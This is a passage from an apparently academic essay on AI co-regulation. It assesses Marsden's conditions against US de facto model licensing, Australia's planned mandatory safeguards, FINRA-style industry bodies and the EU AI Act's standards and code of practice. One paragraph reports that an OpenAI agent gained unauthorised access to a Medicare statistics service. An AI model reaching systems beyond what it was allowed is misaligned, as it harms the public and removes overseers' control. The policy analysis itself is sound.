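Marsden said in the 2023 talk that the "party" might soon end, but he was not confident that the law would end it. Three months earlier, in Monash University's *Monash Experts* (2023), he said that the EU's AI Act "could actually deregulate the AI industry" compared with national laws, and that it would set a very low bar for Australia to match.

Since then, some companies have weakened their promises. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee covering its new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety tests before release. Cave and Marsden used this Prisoners' Dilemma to explain weak compliance among internet firms, and Anthropic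 described its own reasoning in almost the same terms.

In the United States the arrangement is still formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) discusses the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details.

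Companies now face real pressure, unlike under the 2023 pledges, but no statute sets out the tests and the public has little way to see how officials apply them. Marsden's objection to informal state influence over internet bodies applies more strongly here, because these officials can keep a product off the market.

Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes how Australia relied for years on existing general laws and voluntary guidance, beginning with ethics principles in 2019. The government planned mandatory guardrails in 2024 and then dropped them. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Australia's AI policy vacuum* (2025), the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had called AI-specific regulation a "last resort", and by October 2025 the industry minister was promising to rely on voluntary frameworks.

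On 10 November 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory rather than voluntary safeguards. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the planned legislation will require companies with frontier models to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI cyber breaches, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

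A security failure prompted the change. White explains in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash, says in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) that news of the breach took about three months to reach the government and then arrived in a generic inbox. Arora welcomes mandatory reporting but points out that it comes after the damage, and wants written limits on what each agent may do without human approval.

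Marsden correctly forecast the direction of change but expected it too soon. More than three years after his talk, Australia has abandoned one attempt at a law and announced another but not passed it, and the US government still uses the word "voluntary". His concerns about legitimacy and fair procedure played a smaller part than he might have hoped, since the Australian government acted after a model got into a government system.

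### Industry bodies with a regulator behind them

The best evidence for voluntary safety work comes from industries where accidents can be fatal. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines aviation and nuclear power using incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. It concludes that industry consortia were key to improving safety in both, and that similar groups could help with AI by drawing on the companies' expertise and resources. It makes five recommendations to AI consortia and two to national regulators.

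Marsden has used aviation to argue nearly the reverse. In *AI Co-regulation*, the slides for another talk, he calls trams, trains and airlines "incredibly safe" and points to their rigorous regulation, which for British railways goes back to the 1840s. He contrasts them with electric scooters, which he says are only as safe as their unlicensed riders. He wants AI codes of conduct "with teeth".

The two accounts are compatible, because voluntary programmes in aviation and nuclear power operate alongside strict public regulation. American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects their plants and presses managers to fix the problems it finds, and no government agency supervises it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after operators had slept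 on duty. Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), recounts that the institute had already spent years warning the plant's owner, with little success.

So the record in these industries is good evidence that companies can do better than the law requires. It is much weaker evidence about voluntary bodies that substitute for law, which is what AI companies had in the United States when Simpson and colleagues wrote.

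Thomas, a Harvard law student, would back the industry's self-regulatory body with a law, on the model of FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its more than 3,000 member firms and can expel them, and every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and requires most of its directors to be independent. A member that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the Commission and finally to a federal court.

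For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require the leading developers to join an industry body. Thomas suggests the Frontier Model Forum, which every major American developer except xAI had joined by April 2026. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. The body could fine a company that released the model without those tests, and could suspend the model. Small technical changes to the rules could take effect immediately to keep up with the technology, though the agency could reverse them.

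Thomas calls this a self-regulatory organisation, the usual American term. By the European definitions it is co-regulation, and would be at about level 9 on Cave and Marsden's scale, because a statute would compel membership and a public agency would approve the rules. Thomas and Marsden differ mostly in emphasis. Thomas wants a law chiefly to stop companies from undercutting one another on safety, while Marsden wants one so the public can hold the rule-makers to account.

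Thomas's plan would not automatically satisfy Marsden on fair procedure. People under investigation by FINRA lack some of the protections they would have if the government were investigating them, and critics say FINRA is not transparent enough. Thomas proposes to address both problems in the founding statute. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen very powerful members, so its independent directors and supervising agency would need to be unusually willing to confront them.

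*Governing AI Without Agencies* starts from the view that Congress is too slow and divided, and federal agencies too constrained by recent Supreme Court decisions, to regulate AI soon. It proposes that industry bodies write enforceable rules, audit their members and punish violations by withdrawing membership or certification. The government would encourage these bodies through its purchasing, and legislation could come later. The article calls for transparent procedures and due process, which answers part of Marsden's complaint, and identifies competition law as the main limit on what rival companies may agree.

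The scheme really does conflict with Marsden's view here. Until Congress acted, it would be self-regulation that officials encourage, like many of the arrangements in the middle of his scale. A company that lost its certification might get a fair hearing under the body's own rules, but no elected representative would have voted on those rules, and members of the public harmed by a certified model might have no court in which to challenge them.

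## Conditions for acceptable co-regulation, tested on the EU AI Act

Marsden wants a statute behind industry rule-making, but he does not consider a statute sufficient. Across work published between 2004 and 2024, though not in a single list, he also calls for audits by someone outside the industry, a way for people to appeal against a scheme's decisions, courts that can protect their rights, and open and representative rule-making.

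The call for audit came first, in a 2004 report on internet self-regulation that a team at Oxford made to the European Commission. Marsden quotes its conclusion at length in *The Regulated End of Internet Law*. The team thought an imperfect scheme might be better than none, but that people could tolerate only so much imperfection, and only for so long. It recommended "co-regulatory audit as the best balance of fundamental rights and responsive regulation". Presumably, the industry would keep running its own scheme, and an audit with public backing would check it against accepted standards of openness and accountability.

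In 2019 Marsden and Meyer applied the idea to social media and added appeals, calling for "independent appeal and audit of platforms' regulation of their users" as soon as feasible. In *A scientist's opinion* (2019), an interview with the European Science-Media Hub, they said that human review of automated decisions should be independent, fully funded and externally audited.

Marsden and Meyer's study compared six options, from no intervention to a statutory regulator, and rated an unaudited industry code worst. An audited code was better, but its value depended on how independent and rigorous the auditor was, and they knew of no satisfactory example on the internet without formal regulation behind it. The Global Network Initiative, which platforms and internet providers formed in 2008 to respond to government demands, claimed to audit its members, but Marsden and Meyer thought its annual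 reports were too thin to count as an audit.

Under full co-regulation, as they described it, a regulator independent of government would design the scheme. Because it would censor citizens directly, people would need a right of appeal to an independent adjudicator. One principle might be that no platform could suspend an account until a human had checked that the software had not mistaken a person for a bot. Domain names already had a similar safeguard, since a registry could not take one from its owner without a formal process, even if the owner had died.

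The 2019 study did not recommend such a law, and warned that legislating on free expression might be premature and even hazardous. A year later, *Platform values and democratic elections* took a firmer position. It said companies could develop their own ways of regulating users, but "democratically legitimate state regulators or legislatures" would have to approve them and monitor how well they worked.

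The condition about courts comes from Marsden's 2012 argument that judges must be able to test a scheme against fundamental rights. The condition about representation comes from the European definition of co-regulation and became much more prominent in his work once he turned to the AI Act.

### How the AI Act uses standards

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a hard case for these conditions. It sets general requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A provider must manage risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not say how accurate a given system has to be or which test to run.

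Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to draft standards on ten topics, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI has more than 1,000 experts, according to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026). When the committee finishes a draft, outside consultants usually assess whether it matches the legislation. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

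From then on, if a company follows the standard, authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The company draws up a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. The mark does not mean that any public authority has approved the product.

A company may comply without following the standard, but it then has to prove that its own method works. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) cites an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice who thought no manufacturer would take that commercial risk. The Court held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The arrangement is therefore co-regulation in the full sense, because private committees write rules that companies can hardly avoid.

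European product law has used standards for decades to stop machines from injuring people. Gornet and Maxwell point out that, before the AI Act, nobody had used standards or the CE mark to attest that a product respects fundamental rights. The 2003 Agreement would have barred co-regulation in matters of fundamental rights.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Marsden examined this arrangement with Marta Cantero Gamito, a law scholar at the University of Tartu. An early version of their work, *Artificial Intelligence Co-regulation*, credits co-regulation with flexibility and with bringing in expert knowledge. It lists conflicts of interest, weak accountability and a lack of competence to assess human rights as weaknesses.

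In their 2024 article, Cantero Gamito and Marsden concentrate on how much risk is acceptable, a question the Act leaves open, and doubt that technical experts are equipped to answer it. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable", and technical standards will shape how providers identify and address them. Engineers can agree on how much heat a cable must withstand, but how often a system may wrongly reject a qualified applicant may depend on the job, the country and who is harmed by the mistakes.

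They also found that civil society was poorly represented in the committees and often lacked the expertise to take part, and that there was little democratic oversight. They propose reforming the standards route rather than replacing it. They would involve stakeholders while a standard is being written and afterwards, as committees monitor and revise it, and support this with training, certification and surveillance of systems in use. They also want people to assess risks in the particular setting where a system will operate.

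Others had similar worries. Galvagna (2023) wrote in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The Weizenbaum Institute warned in its *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) that relying heavily on standards and conformity assessment could shift regulatory power to private actors.

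### A hiring tool on the standards route

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. An employer tries it on 100 applicants from each of two groups, and has its own way of judging who is qualified. These invented results show why a fairness test is hard to treat as a technical detail:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
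| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants invited | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 10 | 16 |
| Total invited | 50 | 32 |

The software treats the two groups equally in one sense, because it invites 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 20 percent of the unqualified ones in each. But it invites half of group A and less than a third of group B, so it looks discriminatory if we compare invitation rates. To equalise the rates by inviting more people from group B, it would have to invite 18 more, and only four qualified applicants are left in that group. The figures for "qualified" may also be unfair, for instance if the employer based them on the ratings of prejudiced managers.

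Gornet and Maxwell describe a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Critics found it biased against African Americans on one measure, and its maker answered that it was fair on another. Many such measures cannot be satisfied at the same time. If the standard prescribes one, the committee has chosen which inequality matters, but if it leaves the choice open, the vendor can pick the measure on which its product does best.

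Audit is the weakest part of the route. The Act lets the vendor of a hiring tool carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside auditor has to see the tool before it goes on sale. A national authority can investigate later, if it has the staff and a reason to do so. By 2024 Marsden was asking who would audit the AI industry, although he had recommended audit for two decades. The doubt was not entirely new, since he and Meyer had already written that an audit is only as good as the auditor. But his programme still has a gap, because he has said more about the need for independent auditors than about where they would come from or who would pay them.

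The AI Act entitles a rejected job applicant to an explanation of the part an AI system played in the decision, if the decision significantly affects them. Anyone can also complain to the national authority. Neither right is an appeal against the rejection, so to contest it the applicant would probably have to sue under discrimination law. The employer will surely cite the CE mark in its defence, but the presumption of conformity covers only the Act's own requirements, so it should not defeat the claim.

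The courts have done more for openness. Standards bodies normally sell their standards and hold copyright in them. But in March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose four harmonised standards, partly because people may need them to check whether a product complies with the law. The non-profit Public.Resource.Org had brought the case with an Irish group. Gornet and Maxwell note that the ruling left unclear whether the Commission must publish all such standards or only release them on request. Even so, it is the kind of judicial intervention Marsden was hoping for in 2012.

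The hiring tool does badly on representation. Anyone can apply to join a national standards body and, through it, the European committees, but their employer or organisation has to pay the fee and give them time for the meetings. Companies that sell recruitment software have an obvious reason to do so, while job applicants have no organisation of their own. Hennessy and Mügge report complaints from civil society groups that large technology companies have captured the European AI committee and that its work lacks transparency.

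European standards bodies can also adopt international standards, and almost a third of CEN's publications come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, where industry is the largest group. Gornet and Maxwell say that associations for consumers, workers and small businesses have no official right to take part there. An applicant in Lisbon could therefore be subject to a definition of bias that an international committee settled before any European consumer group had commented.

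The Commission exercises more public control than this might suggest. Hennessy and Mügge found its officials actively involved in working groups, especially on fundamental rights, to a degree the Commission itself considers exceptional. Their account rests partly on ten off-the-record interviews, so other researchers cannot easily check it. They warn that too much interference could damage the integrity of European standard-setting. The officials are also unelected, which is a difficulty for Marsden's purposes. Parliament voted for the Act's general requirements, but neither it nor the member states can veto a standard.

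The AI Act only partly requires the assessment of local risks that Cantero Gamito and Marsden want. A public hospital has to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses the hiring tool, but a private retailer that buys the same tool to recruit shop staff generally doesn't have to.

### Could the Act deregulate AI?

In 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, Marsden warned in comments for Monash University that it could deregulate AI. He thought companies could use the law to shield their harmful products from regulation, and saw "very little prospect" of it controlling the worst excesses of AI. The subtitle of his slides on co-regulation refers to the Act's "presumptive deregulation".

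Neither source spells out the legal argument, but the structure of European product law suggests one. A CE mark lets a product circulate throughout the EU, and a member state generally cannot add stricter requirements on matters the EU law already covers. A weak standard would therefore limit what every national parliament could demand.

The warning looks overstated for hiring. The final Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and discrimination and data protection law continue to apply. Marsden himself expected data protection law to do more than the AI Act for several years, noting that the Irish data regulator had just stopped Google from introducing an AI search product. His concern is stronger where no other law covers the harm.

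### The case for standards

Defenders of standards can reply that somebody has to turn "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can test, and that a legislature is badly placed to do it. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) argue in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that the standards have to be detailed and legally clear, yet flexible enough to keep up with the technology. Without standards, each vendor would interpret the Act for itself, and small companies would struggle most.

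Much of this is right, and Marsden's own case studies support it, since technical standards bodies were among the most successful organisations he and Cave examined. Standards can define terms and specify how to run a risk assessment and what records a company must keep. Gornet and Maxwell would also let them define several ways of measuring fairness, so that buyers and regulators could compare products. The hiring tool's vendor would then have to report both the equal treatment of qualified applicants and the unequal invitation rates.

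They think standards should leave regulators and judges to decide which measure takes priority, how much unfairness is tolerable, and how to trade fairness against performance. This is probably the best way to reconcile the practical need for standards with Marsden's objection, but it has a drawback. Companies value a harmonised standard because following it assures them that they have complied with the law. If the standard contains no threshold, a vendor could measure its product carefully, report a terrible result and still have followed it.

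Where harmonised standards are missing or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself instead. A public institution would then be formally responsible for the value judgments, but the executive would again be making them, and the Commission would need many of the same experts.

### The position in December 2026

The committees have been slow to write the standards, which the Commission originally wanted by April 2025. By November of that year, Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 projects published or under way at the European AI committee, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards. That same month the Commission proposed postponing the duties for hiring tools and similar systems, largely because companies were still waiting for the private committee to finish the standards. The duties would start as late as December 2027 instead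 of August 2026, the date elected legislators had set.

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, differently. Its duties for their developers began in August 2025, before any harmonised standard was ready, so a code of practice serves in place of a standard. Independent experts drafted the code with input from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It covers transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

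The code comes closer to Marsden's conditions than the voluntary pledges of 2023 did. Companies did not write it alone, the Commission and the member states judged it adequate, and it is backed by a statute. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it is meeting its duties, though it does not create a presumption of conformity. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did, is still bound by the Act and must show compliance by other means.

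The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers, the "teeth" that Marsden asked for, took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, but members of the public have no comparable way to contest a Commission decision not to act against a model.

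The code also requires outside evaluation of the most powerful models, which is close to the independent audit Marsden has recommended since the 2000s. But a developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
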